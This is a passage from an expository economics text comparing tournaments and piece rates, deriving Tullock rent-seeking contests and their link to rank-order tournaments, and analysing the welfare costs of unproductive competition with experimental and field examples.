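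An entry fee would remove the advantage. The employer could raise the piece rate to 1.128 and charge each worker 0.273 to take the job. Each worker would choose an effort of 1.128, earn 1.273 from the piece rate and keep 1 after the fee. Average pay and effort would be the same as in the tournament. The tournament therefore produces more effort in this example because of limits on what the employer can charge, not because workers respond more strongly to competition.

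Real employers sometimes do face such limits. The piece-rate budget balances only on average, and with σ = 0.5 the total wage bill has a standard deviation of about 0.7, whereas the prize is always 2. Some rewards also can't be divided. A civil servant can't receive a fraction of a promotion for each good report, and the ferry licence is a similar case. O'Keeffe and colleagues note that a company has only one chief executive because it needs clear lines of responsibility, and that legislatures often fix the number of senior posts in a civil service.

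### How hard people worked in experiments

Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987), in *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, tested the theory in the laboratory with 225 students from economics courses at New York University. They ran ten experiments, most of them lasting 12 rounds. Each student chose an "effort" from a table of numbers from 0 to 100, where higher numbers cost more. The experimenters then added a random number, and in the tournaments the student with the higher total received the larger payment. They set the payments so that the theory predicted the same effort in the basic tournament as under the piece rate.

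Average effort was similar. By the last round, it was close to the prediction in the tournaments between equal players, and the experimenters could not reject the hypothesis that it was the same under the piece rate. But the theory predicted individual contestants' effort badly, because it varied so much. *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, a set of Karlsruhe University slides about the experiments by Preuß, Schweda and Worch, reports that the variance of effort under the piece rate was less than a third of that in each of the other nine experiments.

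Variation in effort raises the average cost of effort even if the average effort is right, because each additional unit of effort costs more than the one before. In the illustration, if half of the workers choose an effort of 0.5 and half choose 1.5, they produce as much on average as if everyone had chosen 1, but their average cost is 0.625 instead of 0.5.

Bull and colleagues attributed the variation in effort to the difficulty of playing a game. A student on a piece rate only has to find the best number in a table, while one in a tournament must also guess what the rival will do. In a follow-up, effort varied less when students played against an automaton that always chose the same number, which they knew. Telling them more about a human rival's past choices did not reduce the variation.

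Eriksson, Teyssier and Villeval (2006), in *Effort Self-Selection and the Efficiency of Tournaments*, offer another explanation, that earlier experiments had forced people to compete. They gave 120 students a similar task for 20 rounds. Some students were assigned a scheme, and others chose between a piece rate and a tournament before each round. The payments made the two schemes equally attractive to a risk-neutral person, though the predicted effort was 39 under the piece rate and 48 in the tournament.

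When the experimenters assigned the schemes, effort again varied much more in the tournament. Among students who had chosen to compete, effort varied much less and was higher on average. Students chose mainly according to their attitude to risk, and the more risk-averse tended to choose the piece rate. This suggests that some of the variation found by Bull and colleagues came from people who would have avoided a tournament if they could. A firm whose staff chose to compete may therefore get results that another firm could not reproduce by imposing a tournament on everyone.

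In *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019) hired students at an American university for a real, if tedious, job instead of having them choose a number from a table. They truthfully told the students that they were testing a tablet program for a professor's research. The students tapped red squares as they appeared and earned a point for each one. Occasional gold squares were worth five points, which added some luck. Everyone received $25 and had to work for at least ten minutes, after which they could leave or continue for up to 40 minutes in total.

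The students worked in rooms of two men and two women. Each room had one of four pay schemes: no bonus, a $15 prize for the person with the most points, a $30 prize for the person with the most points, or a piece rate of 3⅓ cents a point. Miller and colleagues set the piece rate to match what the $30 prize had cost them per point. They measured effort by counting how often a student tapped the button to move to the next screen.

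| Bonus on top of $25 | Average minutes worked | Average taps per student | Stayed all 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 80.2 | 6.7% |
| $15 prize | 25.9 | 132.0 | 41.7% |
| Piece rate | 30.3 | 149.4 | 48.2% |
| $30 prize | 29.8 | 151.0 | 55.0% |

The $30 tournament prize increased work time and effort by about 1% compared with the piece rate, and total effort showed no statistically significant differences among the three bonus schemes. The increase of "over 80%" reported in the abstract is relative to no bonus. Nearly all of that gain came from students staying longer, since those still working tapped only about 4% faster with the prize than with no bonus. The prize added 30% to the wage bill but reduced the employer's cost per tap by about a third. The piece rate reduced costs by a similar amount.

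The experiment was too small to show that the piece rate and the $30 prize are equivalent. Each scheme had only 14 or 15 rooms, and the results are compatible with the piece rate producing anything from about 28 fewer taps per student than the $30 prize to about 25 more. The 40-minute limit may also have hidden some differences, because around half of the students under each scheme reached it.

Despite the similar averages, men stayed significantly longer than women when the prize was $30, but not under any other scheme. In the $30 tournament, men averaged about 169 taps and women about 133, while under the piece rate both averaged about 149.

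## Tullock's contest and its formal link to the tournament

An employer who runs a tournament chooses the prizes to get work done. In Tullock's 1980 contest, the prize already exists and the contestants only decide how much to spend on winning it. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, describe the simplest case as two players bidding for a political favour of known value. (The R in their title is the exponent m below.) Neither player gets his bid back. The higher bidder is more likely to win but isn't certain to, because the politician may have other considerations or be unable to tell exactly who bid more.

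### Tullock's model

A contest success function is the rule that turns everyone's spending into each contestant's chance of winning. In Tullock's version, a contestant who spends xᵢ wins with probability

xᵢᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ)

where n is the number of contestants. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly extra spending raises the chance of winning. If m = 0, spending makes no difference. If m = 1, the chance of winning equals one's share of total spending, as if each dollar bought a raffle ticket, and economists call this a lottery contest. Someone who spends twice as much as a single rival wins 67% of the time when m = 1, 80% when m = 2 and 89% when m = 3. As m grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins and the losers still pay their bids.

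The formula is less arbitrary than it may look. Stergios Skaperdas proved in 1996 that it is the only one with a certain list of properties, as Corchón reports in *The theory of contests*. For example, the chances of winning are the same whether spending is measured in dollars or cents, and removing one contestant does not change the relative chances of the others. Corchón finds the second property debatable. In a football league, results against a third team can decide which of the other two finishes first, so removing that team can change their relative chances.

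To find the equilibrium, suppose that each of the other n − 1 contestants spends y. A contestant who spends x expects

R × xᵐ / (xᵐ + (n − 1)yᵐ) − x

He spends more until another dollar raises his expected winnings by exactly one dollar:

R × m × xᵐ⁻¹ × (n − 1)yᵐ / (xᵐ + (n − 1)yᵐ)² = 1

When everyone spends the same amount, x equals y and the left side reduces to m(n − 1)R/(n²x). Each contestant therefore spends

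x = m(n − 1)R/n²

Multiplying by n gives total spending, and dividing that by R gives dissipation:

m(n − 1)/n

With a rent of R = 100 and m = 1, two contestants spend 25 each. At that point, an extra dollar raises a contestant's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth a dollar. The table shows larger contests with the same R and m.

| Contestants | Spending by each | Total spending | Average net gain for each |
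|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

As the number of contestants grows, each spends less, but their total spending rises toward m times the rent. If m = 1, Posner's ten firms would each spend $90,000 on their $1 million monopoly, close to the $100,000 he assumed. The two ferry firms would each spend $250,000, as in the earlier example.

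A contestant's best reply first rises and then falls as the rival spends more. With two contestants, a rent of 100 and m = 1, the best reply is to spend 16 against a rival who spends 4, 25 against one who spends 25, 16 against one who spends 64, and nothing against one who spends 100. Contestants therefore spend most when the rival spends the same amount as they do.

The number of contestants may depend on the rent. Corchón lets people choose between joining the contest and earning a fixed amount elsewhere, much as Krueger's farmers left the land to compete for licences. If they could earn 1 elsewhere, ten people would compete for a rent of 100, because each would then expect a net gain of 1. They would spend 90 on the contest, which is 90% dissipation, and give up earnings of 10, so the total cost would equal the rent. If they could earn only 0.25 elsewhere, 20 people would compete and spend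 95 in total.

### Can people spend more than the rent?

The formula allows dissipation to exceed 100%. If m = 3 and R = 100, it implies that two contestants spend 75 each, a total of 150. Tullock devoted much of his 1980 paper to cases like this, which would mean that competition for a rent could waste more than the rent was worth.

But someone who spends 75 for an even chance of winning 100 loses 25 on average, and could avoid the loss by spending nothing. The equation had compared 75 with slightly higher and lower amounts and found that 75 was the best of them. It did not compare 75 with staying out. In general, the average net gain is

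R(n − m(n − 1))/n²

which is negative when m is greater than n/(n − 1). The formula for spending therefore works only up to that limit, which is 2 for two contestants and 1.11 for ten.

If there are two contestants and m is above 2, it is not an equilibrium for one to stay out either. Once one drops out, the other can cut his spending to almost nothing, which gives the first a reason to return. With more contestants, some can stay out permanently. For example, if ten firms compete for a rent of 100 and m = 1.5, it is an equilibrium for two of them to spend 37.5 each and for the other eight to spend nothing. Any of the eight would expect a loss if it entered.

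For two contestants and m above 2, Baye and colleagues showed that a mixed-strategy equilibrium exists, in which both choose their spending at random. They also proved that total spending can't exceed the rent on average. A contestant can avoid any loss by spending nothing, so nobody has a negative expected gain in equilibrium. Somebody always wins the rent, so the contestants' gains add up to the rent minus their total spending, and this sum can't be negative on average.

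In one of their examples, the prize is worth 3, m = 3 and contestants can spend only whole units. Each contestant spends nothing with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Together they spend 2.57 on average, or 86% of the prize. In about 18% of contests both spend 2, so they spend 4 in total on a prize worth 3. If contestants can spend any amount, they dissipate the whole rent on average.

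Tullock was therefore wrong about averages, but total spending still often exceeds the rent in individual contests. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculate that this happens in an all-pay auction half the time with two contestants and 44% of the time with a very large number. Ewerhart (2015), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, finds that for some finite values of m, overspending is even more likely than in the all-pay auction.

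The correction also changed how economists interpreted an experiment. In 1989 Edward Millner and Michael Pratt had people compete in pairs for a prize of $8. With m = 1 the contestants dissipated 56% of it, against a prediction of 50%. With m = 3 they dissipated 84%, which looked like a complete failure of the theory because the uncorrected formula predicted 150%. Baye and colleagues put the correct prediction between 97.5% and 100%, or about 94% after allowing for the rounding of payments to the nearest 25 cents. The observed figure did not differ significantly from 94%. (The experiment also let people add to their spending over a short period, so it did not match the model exactly.)

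### Why lobbying looks small

Tullock noticed that people spend less on seeking rents than the rents are worth, a gap economists call the Tullock paradox. Nobody has good data on the gap, and Hillman and Ursprung point out that governments that create rents for their own political benefit have little incentive to collect any. Researchers have instead used proxies such as the number of lawyers, expensive restaurants and golf courses in capital cities. Some of the gap may just be unmeasured spending.

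Tullock's preferred explanation was political accountability. A government that wants to favour bus drivers can't easily hand them money, because voters would notice. It can instead run unprofitable routes, which require more drivers. Suppose this costs taxpayers $100 million and drivers gain only $30 million. People will lobby less than they would for a direct payment of $100 million, because they are competing for only $30 million. But taxpayers are also paying for nearly empty buses, so a small amount of lobbying doesn't imply a small amount of waste.

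He also blamed free-riding within interest groups. Suppose two groups of 100 farmers compete for a subsidy worth $10,000 to each member of the winning group, or $1 million in total. Each farmer decides for himself how much to contribute, and m = 1. Corchón shows that a group's total contribution does not depend on its size if the cost of contributing is proportional to the amount. Each group therefore raises $2,500, as much as a single farmer competing for $10,000 would spend. Together the groups spend $5,000, so dissipation is 0.5%.

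Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, list other explanations, including risk aversion, uncertainty about the number of rivals and differences in how much contestants value the rent. Differences in value can have a large effect. With m = 1, if a licence is worth 100 to one firm and 25 to another, the first spends only 16 and the second only 4.

Any full explanation also has to account for laboratory experiments, where people often spend more than the prize is worth. Dickson and colleagues suggest that each additional dollar of a rent may matter less to contestants than the one before. Contestants would then compete hard for small rents, like the few dollars on offer in an experiment, and spend a smaller share of the value of large ones. In one version of the model, dissipation halves each time the rent quadruples. The assumption seems more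 plausible for individuals than for companies, whose shareholders presumably value the tenth million dollars about as much as the first.

A low m would also explain the paradox. If m were 0.1, even a crowded contest would consume only about a tenth of the rent. But m is hard to observe, so choosing a low value just restates the puzzle unless there is a separate reason to think lobbying has little effect on who wins. The link with tournaments gives one possible reason, because m depends on luck.

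### Tullock's probabilities in a tournament

Suppose that each contestant's performance is

log x + ε

and that the best performance wins the whole rent. This is a rank-order tournament in which log x takes the place of effort, μ. Using the logarithm means that each doubling of spending improves performance by the same amount. Luck, ε, follows a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the side of good luck. The probability that luck is below any level t is

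exp(−e^(−mt))

The winning probabilities are then exactly Tullock's. A contestant who spends x performs below t if his luck is below t − log x, and the formula for luck gives this a probability of

exp(−xᵐ × e^(−mt))

To find the probability that all of his rivals perform below t, multiply their separate probabilities together. This adds up their values of xᵐ, so the best of the rivals performs like a single opponent whose xᵐ equals their sum, S. The difference between two contestants' Gumbel luck follows a logistic distribution, which makes the chance of beating this opponent

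xᵐ / (xᵐ + S)

That is Tullock's formula. The standard deviation of each contestant's luck is about 1.28/m, so doubling it halves m. When m is low, spending has little effect on who wins because luck usually matters more.

The equilibrium spending also matches. In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, workers stop where the marginal cost of effort equals the prize spread multiplied by g(0). Here the winner gets R and the loser gets nothing, so the spread is R, and with two contestants g(0) is m/4. Raising log x by 0.01 means spending about 1% more, which costs 0.01 times x, so the marginal cost is x. The tournament's condition therefore becomes

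x = mR/4

Tullock's formula gives the same amount when n = 2. With R = 100 and m = 1, it is 25 again.

Both models also lose their pure-strategy equilibrium at the same point, when m rises above 2. In the tournament, the standard deviation of luck then falls below about 0.64, which is too little to sustain that equilibrium.

Drugov and colleagues trace the mathematics back at least to Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on how people choose among alternatives. Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, derived Tullock's formula by multiplying each contestant's effort by luck instead of adding luck to the logarithm of effort. Luck then has to follow an inverse exponential distribution, so its logarithm follows a Gumbel distribution.

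With three or more contestants, no other distribution of luck produces exactly these probabilities. Fu and Lu (2008) prove this for the logarithmic version in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*. With two contestants, other distributions can produce them too. Lazear and Rosen's formulas for g(0) used normal luck, so that tournament is only approximately a Tullock contest. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, suggest that economists have used normal luck less often because it gives no simple formula for the chance of winning. The two kinds of luck can give similar results. If m = 1, someone who spends twice as much as a rival wins 67% of the time, compared with 65% under normal luck of the same standard deviation. If he spends ten times as much, the figures are 91% and 90%.

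### Best ideas and patent races

Gumbel luck is a natural assumption when contestants make many attempts and only the best one counts, because the highest of many random results tends to follow a Gumbel distribution. Fu and Lu give the examples of weightlifters, whom judges rank by their best lift, and architects, who submit only their best idea to a competition. A lawyer may similarly present only the most favourable evidence.

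The lottery contest has an even simpler interpretation, which Drugov and colleagues take from a 1999 model of innovation contests by Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee. Firms draw ideas from the same pool, and the firm with the best idea wins. If one firm draws 30 of the 100 ideas drawn in total, it has a 30% chance of having the best one. If each idea costs the same, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

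A patent race can lead to the same formula. In the standard model, a firm's spending determines how soon it is likely to make a discovery, and the first firm to make one gets the patent. If one firm makes discoveries at an average rate of three per decade and its rival at a rate of one, the faster firm has a 75% chance of being first. If each firm's rate is proportional to xᵐ, the firms' chances are exactly those in a Tullock contest. Baye and Hoppe (2003) established the connection between these three kinds of contest (*The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*).

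A firm might therefore spend as much on a laboratory as on lobbying for a licence of equal value. Strategic equivalence concerns only the contestants' choices, so it does not account for the possibility that the laboratory produces a useful invention, or produces it sooner.

### What the equivalence covers

Taking logarithms of two outputs changes the gap between them but not which is higher. A tournament pays only for rank, so contestants are indifferent to whether the organiser compares outputs or their logarithms. A tournament in which luck multiplies effort is therefore the same game as one in which luck adds to it, provided that the cost of effort and the distribution of luck are converted to the new scale.

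Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest "additive"?*, show exactly when a tournament is equivalent to Lazear and Rosen's additive one. The condition concerns how much luck (they call it skill) could replace a little effort without changing output. The two tournaments are equivalent if this amount is the product of a function of effort alone and a function of luck alone. Many standard production functions meet this condition, including the multiplicative one. The equivalence also holds when contestants are risk averse or differ from each other.

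The best prizes can still differ between equivalent technologies if the distribution of skill stays the same, so an employer can't choose prizes from the equivalence alone. Giebe and Gürtler give the example of exponentially distributed skill, where many people have a little and a few have a lot. If skill adds to effort, every set of prizes that gives nothing to the person in last place produces the same effort, but if skill multiplies effort, giving everything to the winner is best.

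Piece rates do not carry over in the same way, because they depend on the size of output, not just its rank. If m = 1, for example, the product of spending and luck has no finite average, so a piece rate based on it would have an unlimited average cost. A piece rate based on its logarithm would have a finite cost. The tournament is the same on either scale. The equivalence therefore connects Tullock's contest to Lazear and Rosen's tournament, but comparing it with their piece rate still requires deciding what the payer measures.

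Results about tournaments can be applied to rent-seeking, though perhaps for the opposite purpose. Drugov and colleagues calculate the minimum standard that produces the most effort in a lottery contest. With two contestants and a rent of 100, this standard raises each one's spending from 25 to about 28.4, although about 14% of the time neither meets it and nobody gets the prize. An employer might want to set such a standard, while an official awarding a licence might want to avoid it.

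Contestants in both literatures must decide how much to spend for a slightly better chance of a prize. The two settings differ in who sets the prize and whether anyone values the effort. With two workers and Gumbel luck, Lazear and Rosen's competing employers would set a spread of V/g(0), or 4V/m. If better measurement doubled m, they would halve the spread and effort would stay the same. The ferry licence, however, would still be worth $1 million, so if m doubled from 1 to 2, the two firms would double their combined spending from $500,000 to $1 million.

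## Comparing welfare when effort has no social value

In Lazear and Rosen's model, V is the value of a unit of output both to the payer and to society. When the social value share, θ, is below 1, society gains only θV from each unit. A worker who produces μ on average therefore adds

θVμ − C(μ)

to everyone's combined gains. His pay is a transfer, so it affects welfare only through the effort it induces. The illustrations below assume risk-neutral workers, V = 1 and C(μ) = μ²/2 unless they give other values.

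### If a planner chose the pay

A planner who wanted the largest gain for society would want workers to stop where one more unit costs them as much as it adds for everyone, C'(μ) = θV. Workers on a piece rate stop where C'(μ) = r, and workers in a tournament stop where C'(μ) equals the prize spread multiplied by g(0). The planner would therefore choose

r = θV

W1 − W2 = θV/g(0)

In the earlier sales example, the company earned $100 on a sale, but $70 of that was profit a competitor would otherwise have made, so the planner would set the commission at $30. In the illustration with σ = 0.5, a θ of 0.3 would reduce the best piece rate from 1 to 0.3 and the best spread from 1.772 to 0.532. Effort would be 0.3 under either scheme.

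When θ is zero, the best piece rate and the best spread are both zero, so both schemes amount to a fixed payment. The equality that Lazear and Rosen proved still holds, but only because the best version of each scheme gives workers no reason to make an effort. The planner should therefore use neither scheme.

A planner would have to find out the value of θ, which the payer's accounts don't show. A sales ledger records a sale taken from a competitor the same way as a sale to a new customer. The employer has little reason to tell them apart, since both bring in $100.

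### If the payer profits and society does not

Under both schemes, competing employers induce the effort at which C'(μ) = V, whatever θ is. When θ is below 1, this effort exceeds the socially optimal level, though it may still be better than none.

Whether it is better depends on how quickly the cost of effort rises. If cost is proportional to μᵏ, with k greater than 1, a worker's total cost is always μC'(μ)/k. At the effort that employers induce, this equals Vμ/k. Society's net gain from each worker is therefore

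(θ − 1/k) × Vμ

and it is negative whenever θ is below 1/k. With quadratic costs, k is 2 and the threshold is one half. If k is 4, it is one quarter, because most of the worker's output then costs him very little and only the last units are expensive.

For quadratic costs and V = 1, employers induce an effort of 1. The table compares this with the best effort for society.

| θ | Best effort for society | Society's gain per worker at the best effort | Society's gain per worker at an effort of 1 |
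|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.045 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At θ = 0.8, excessive effort hardly matters, since society gets 0.3 out of a possible 0.32. At θ = 0, society loses 0.5 per worker, the whole cost of the effort.

A lawsuit over money has a low θ. Suppose that each unit of a lawyer's output moves 1 from the opponent to the client, and that both sides hire a lawyer on the usual terms. Each client gains 1 from their own lawyer, pays that lawyer 1 and loses 1 to the other side's lawyer, so each ends up 1 worse off than if nobody had hired one. Each lawyer earns 1 for work with an effort cost of 0.5. Together, the two clients and their lawyers lose 1, or 0.5 per lawyer. The waste would be the same whether a law firm paid its lawyers a share of what they win or promoted whoever wins the most, as long as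 it used the competitive piece rate or spread.

Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, looked for this pattern in New Jersey. From 1978 to 1995, when police and fire unions there could not agree on a wage increase with the local authorities, the default was for an arbitrator to choose one side's final offer. These are the results from 814 cases:

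| Who had a lawyer | Cases the employer won |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 41% |
| Union only | 19% |
| Employer only | 71% |
| Both sides | 45% |

After adjusting for each side's offers, hiring a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. But when both sides hired one, the employer won about as often as when neither did. Hiring was still rational for each side, because a lawyer could move the expected award by more than 2%, and a permanent 1% raise for one police officer was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 in total. Legal fees were about $5,000 for the union and up to $15,000 for the employer, so Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a lawyer would pay for itself in a bargaining unit of only five to ten people. Over the years, nearly all parties came to use lawyers.

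The parties chose whether to hire a lawyer, so the lawyers' apparent effect could partly reflect the strength of the cases they took. Ashenfelter and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found similar patterns in other kinds of dispute. In Pittsburgh, arbitrators awarded plaintiffs 60% of what they claimed when neither side had a lawyer and 65% when both did. After paying a lawyer the traditional third of that 65%, a plaintiff would have kept only 43% of the claim. But plaintiffs without a lawyer got just 24% when the defendant had one, which explains why people hired lawyers anyway.

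### If the budget is fixed

The two schemes are equally wasteful when employers compete to set the pay, but not when the amount of money is fixed. The earlier example had a budget of 2 for two workers and no base wage or entry fee. Now suppose the two workers are department heads arguing over a bonus pool, and their effort goes entirely into impressing head office. Head office could pay each of them according to how good a case they make, which is a piece rate, or give the whole pool to the more impressive one, which is a tournament. They exert the same effort as in the earlier example, but it now has no value to society.

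| Scheme | Effort by each | Total cost of effort | Cost as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Tournament, σ = 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 64% |
| Tournament, σ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 16% |

The bonuses are a transfer, so the third column is society's loss when θ is zero. The scheme that induces more effort does more harm. That scheme is the tournament when σ = 0.5 and the piece rate when σ = 1. An employer who chose the tournament to get more effort would succeed when σ = 0.5, but society's loss would be 27% larger than under the piece rate.

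In this example, the tournament's total cost of effort is 1/(πσ²), all of it wasted, whereas an equal split would waste nothing. Doubling σ cuts the waste to a quarter, because a more random result gives the department heads less reason to compete. More accurate judging would therefore make this contest worse, although it would induce more work from employees whose effort was useful.

More effort can be harmful even when some of it is productive. With quadratic costs, the scheme that induces more effort is better for society only if θV is greater than the average of the two effort levels. If V = 1 and σ = 1, the piece rate is better only if θ is above 0.78. If V = 1 and σ = 0.5, the tournament is worse even when θ is 1, because the piece rate then induces the efficient effort. If V = 2 and σ = 0.5, the tournament is better if θ is above about 0.53.

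### Why competition does not reduce the waste

In Lazear and Rosen's labour market, the threat of losing staff to a firm with a narrower prize spread protects workers from excessive effort, but it doesn't protect anybody outside the contract. If θ is 0.3, an employer could adopt the planner's piece rate of 0.3 and pay out the rest of its workers' output as a base wage. Each worker would end up with only 0.255 after the cost of effort, compared with 0.5 at a firm that paid a piece rate of 1. The employer would lose its staff, so competition keeps effort at 1, which is too high for society.

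An official who awards a licence does not face even this limited pressure, because the contestants pay for their own effort. In a lottery contest between two firms, each expects to gain a quarter of the rent after its costs. They would therefore rather compete for a $2 million licence than a $1 million one, although they would waste twice as much on it. If officials competed to attract contestants, they would probably offer bigger rents. The two firms would prefer an official who tossed a coin for the same licence, but usually only one official can award it.

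Politics may limit some waste that the market doesn't. As Hillman and Ursprung recount, Gary Becker argued in the 1980s that competition between interest groups favours policies that waste little. If a tax distorts people's choices, taxpayers lose more than a dollar for each dollar the government collects, while recipients may gain less than a dollar. Taxpayers therefore have more reason to lobby against a wasteful transfer than recipients have to lobby for it. But Becker left the cost of lobbying out of his conclusion about efficiency. Toke Aidt later showed that the argument also requires every group to be organised and active, so an inefficient policy can win if taxpayers stay passive.

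Becker recognised that all groups could gain by agreeing to spend less on influence. He suggested that limits on campaign contributions and the registration of lobbyists might be such agreements, but said little was known about how well they worked. The two sides in New Jersey had the same incentive, since both could have saved their legal fees by agreeing not to hire lawyers. They dealt with each other repeatedly, which should make such an agreement easier to sustain, yet cooperation declined over time.

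Workers in a tournament may agree among themselves to exert no effort. This is a risk for the employer when effort is productive, but society is better off with such an agreement when effort has no social value (θ = 0). Competition law and employment contracts generally treat agreements not to compete as a problem, which they usually are for productive work.

Some institutions also reduce the waste without any agreement between the contestants. Tullock explained low spending on lobbying by political accountability and free-riding, and Hillman and Ursprung expect both to restrain rent-seeking more in democracies than in autocracies. They also cite Roger Congleton's finding that an individual who hands out rents can be expected to attract more rent-seeking than a committee would. These restraints would make rents smaller or less fiercely contested without a rival having to offer contestants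 a better deal.

### Transfers, lobbyists' incomes and by-products

The losses above assume that the whole cost of effort is a cost to society. Part of it may be a transfer, such as a bribe. If a share t of the contestants' costs goes to other people as income they do nothing to earn, the threshold for a loss falls from 1/k to

(1 − t)/k

With quadratic costs and t = 0.5, society loses only if θ is below one quarter. This result is too favourable to bribery if, as Krueger and Posner both argued, bribes lead people to compete for the official's job. When officials have to pass some of their bribes to their superiors, people have reason to compete for the superiors' jobs too.

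Makovi (2015), in *The Welfare Costs of Rent-Seeking*, argues that lobbying is itself a transfer because lobbyists earn an income from it. He points out that the workers who build a tunnel to nowhere benefit from their wages, and that lobbyists likewise do not regard their fees as wasted. He concludes that calling lobbying a waste means speaking for a "society" that does not exist apart from its members, whose gains and losses an economist can't objectively add up.

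The lobbyists' income is already in the calculation, though. In the lawsuit example, each client pays 1 and each lawyer receives 1, so the fees cancel out. The remaining loss is the 0.5 that each lawyer gives up by doing the work, such as time they could have spent on something else. Identifying the loss also doesn't require weighing one person's gain against another's. Each client could pay their lawyer 0.5 to stay at home. The lawyers would be as well off as before, and each client would lose 0.5 instead of 1. Makovi accepts that society suffers a loss if some of its members lose and nobody gains, which is what happens if the clients fight the lawsuit instead of choosing this arrangement.

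A more serious objection is that rent-seeking often has useful by-products, which would raise θ above zero. *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts* (Chung, 1996) collects several examples from other economists. When the United States regulated air fares, airlines competed for passengers with lavish service, which the passengers enjoyed. Spending on a lawsuit may give the court information that helps it decide correctly, and patent lawyers may clarify who owns what. In New Jersey, Ashenfelter and colleagues found some evidence that lawyers initially moderated their clients' unrealistic expectations. Effort can also reveal which contestant would make the best use of the prize, but this benefit needs a separate model.

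By-products of this kind raise θ, but not necessarily to 1/k. Trading in shares, another of Chung's examples, helps bring share prices closer to what the companies are worth. But high-frequency traders compete to react to the same information a tiny fraction of a second before anyone else, which is a rank-order contest for speed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in such races in global equity markets. An average race is worth only about half of the smallest amount by which a price can change, but there are many races, and six firms account for over 80% of the wins and losses. Other people probably benefit little from a price adjusting so slightly sooner. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market rules that eliminated the races would make trading 17% cheaper by one measure. The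 $5 billion is the size of the prize, however, and the firms may spend less than that trying to win it.

### When effort enlarges the prize

In the contests so far, the rent has not depended on how hard people compete. Chung studies a lottery contest in which the rent, R(E), grows with the contestants' total effort, E, but at a diminishing rate. For example, the rent might be the profit from a new product that becomes more valuable as the competing firms do more research in total. Society's gain is R(E) − E, which is largest when one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit to the rent.

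One might expect contestants to do too little in this case, because each bears the full cost of his effort while his rivals may receive the larger rent. Chung proves that they always do too much. A contestant who spends x wins with probability x/E, so he expects

(x/E) × R(E) − x = (x/E) × (R(E) − E)

On average, each contestant therefore receives a share of society's net gain equal to his share of total effort. Suppose total effort is at the level that maximizes this net gain. If one contestant then does slightly more, the net gain hardly changes, but his share of it rises. Every contestant has this incentive, so total effort exceeds that level.

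In Chung's example, the rent is 2√E. These are the results for different numbers of contestants:

| Contestants | Total effort | Rent | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 3.61 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| Very many | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A single contestant is certain to get the rent and chooses the level of effort that is best for society. Adding a second contestant raises the rent by half, but total effort more than doubles and society's net gain falls by a quarter. With very many contestants, the rent is twice as large as with one, but society's net gain is zero.

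Dissipation is a poor measure of waste here because the contestants' effort creates some of the rent. Two contestants together spend 2.25 on a rent of 3, so dissipation is 75%, but society loses only 25% of the gain it could have had. Chung proposes measuring waste by this lost share of the potential gain, which equals ordinary dissipation when the rent is fixed.

The proof applies to the lottery contest, in which the decisiveness m is 1. If effort has a weak enough effect on who wins, contestants do too little. In the example, effort is right when m is 0.5, too low below that value and too high above it. If m is 0.25, two contestants make a total effort of only 0.56, when the best level is 1. An organiser of a productive contest might therefore want to make it more decisive, but only up to a point.

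### When effort makes it more likely that somebody wins

Effort can also be useful because it makes someone more likely to succeed at all. Two laboratories looking for a drug may both fail, whereas one of the ferry firms is certain to get the licence. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2017), in *Productive and unproductive competition*, model this by including the possibility that nobody wins. In a simple version, a contestant who spends x against a rival who spends y wins with probability

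x/(z + x + y)

where z represents the difficulty of the task. The winner gains V, and society gains T if either contestant wins.

Their ratio of T to V is similar to θ, and they use it to divide contests into five types. Competition is "destructive" if the ratio is negative, as with many crimes, and "unproductive" if it is zero, as in Tullock's contests. Competition is "semi-productive" if the ratio is between zero and one, and they class political campaigns and commercial advertising this way. It is "productive" if the ratio is one and "super-productive" if the ratio is above one, as when an invention continues to benefit people after its patent expires.

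These labels sound as if productive competition should involve about the right amount of effort. In the model, it involves too much. Each contestant counts his whole increase in the chance of winning as a benefit, but part of it comes from his rival's chance, and that part is worth nothing to society. If both contestants spend x in equilibrium, effort is excessive unless T/V is at least

1 + x/z

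For example, if the prize is worth 100 to each of two firms and z is 48, each firm spends 16. Each then has a 20% chance of winning, and there is a 60% chance that neither does. If the prize is also worth 100 to society, the best spending would be about 10.6 each. Spending 16 each would be best only if the prize were worth 133 to society. The loss from overspending is modest, since the expected net gain to society is still 8, compared with a maximum of 9.4.

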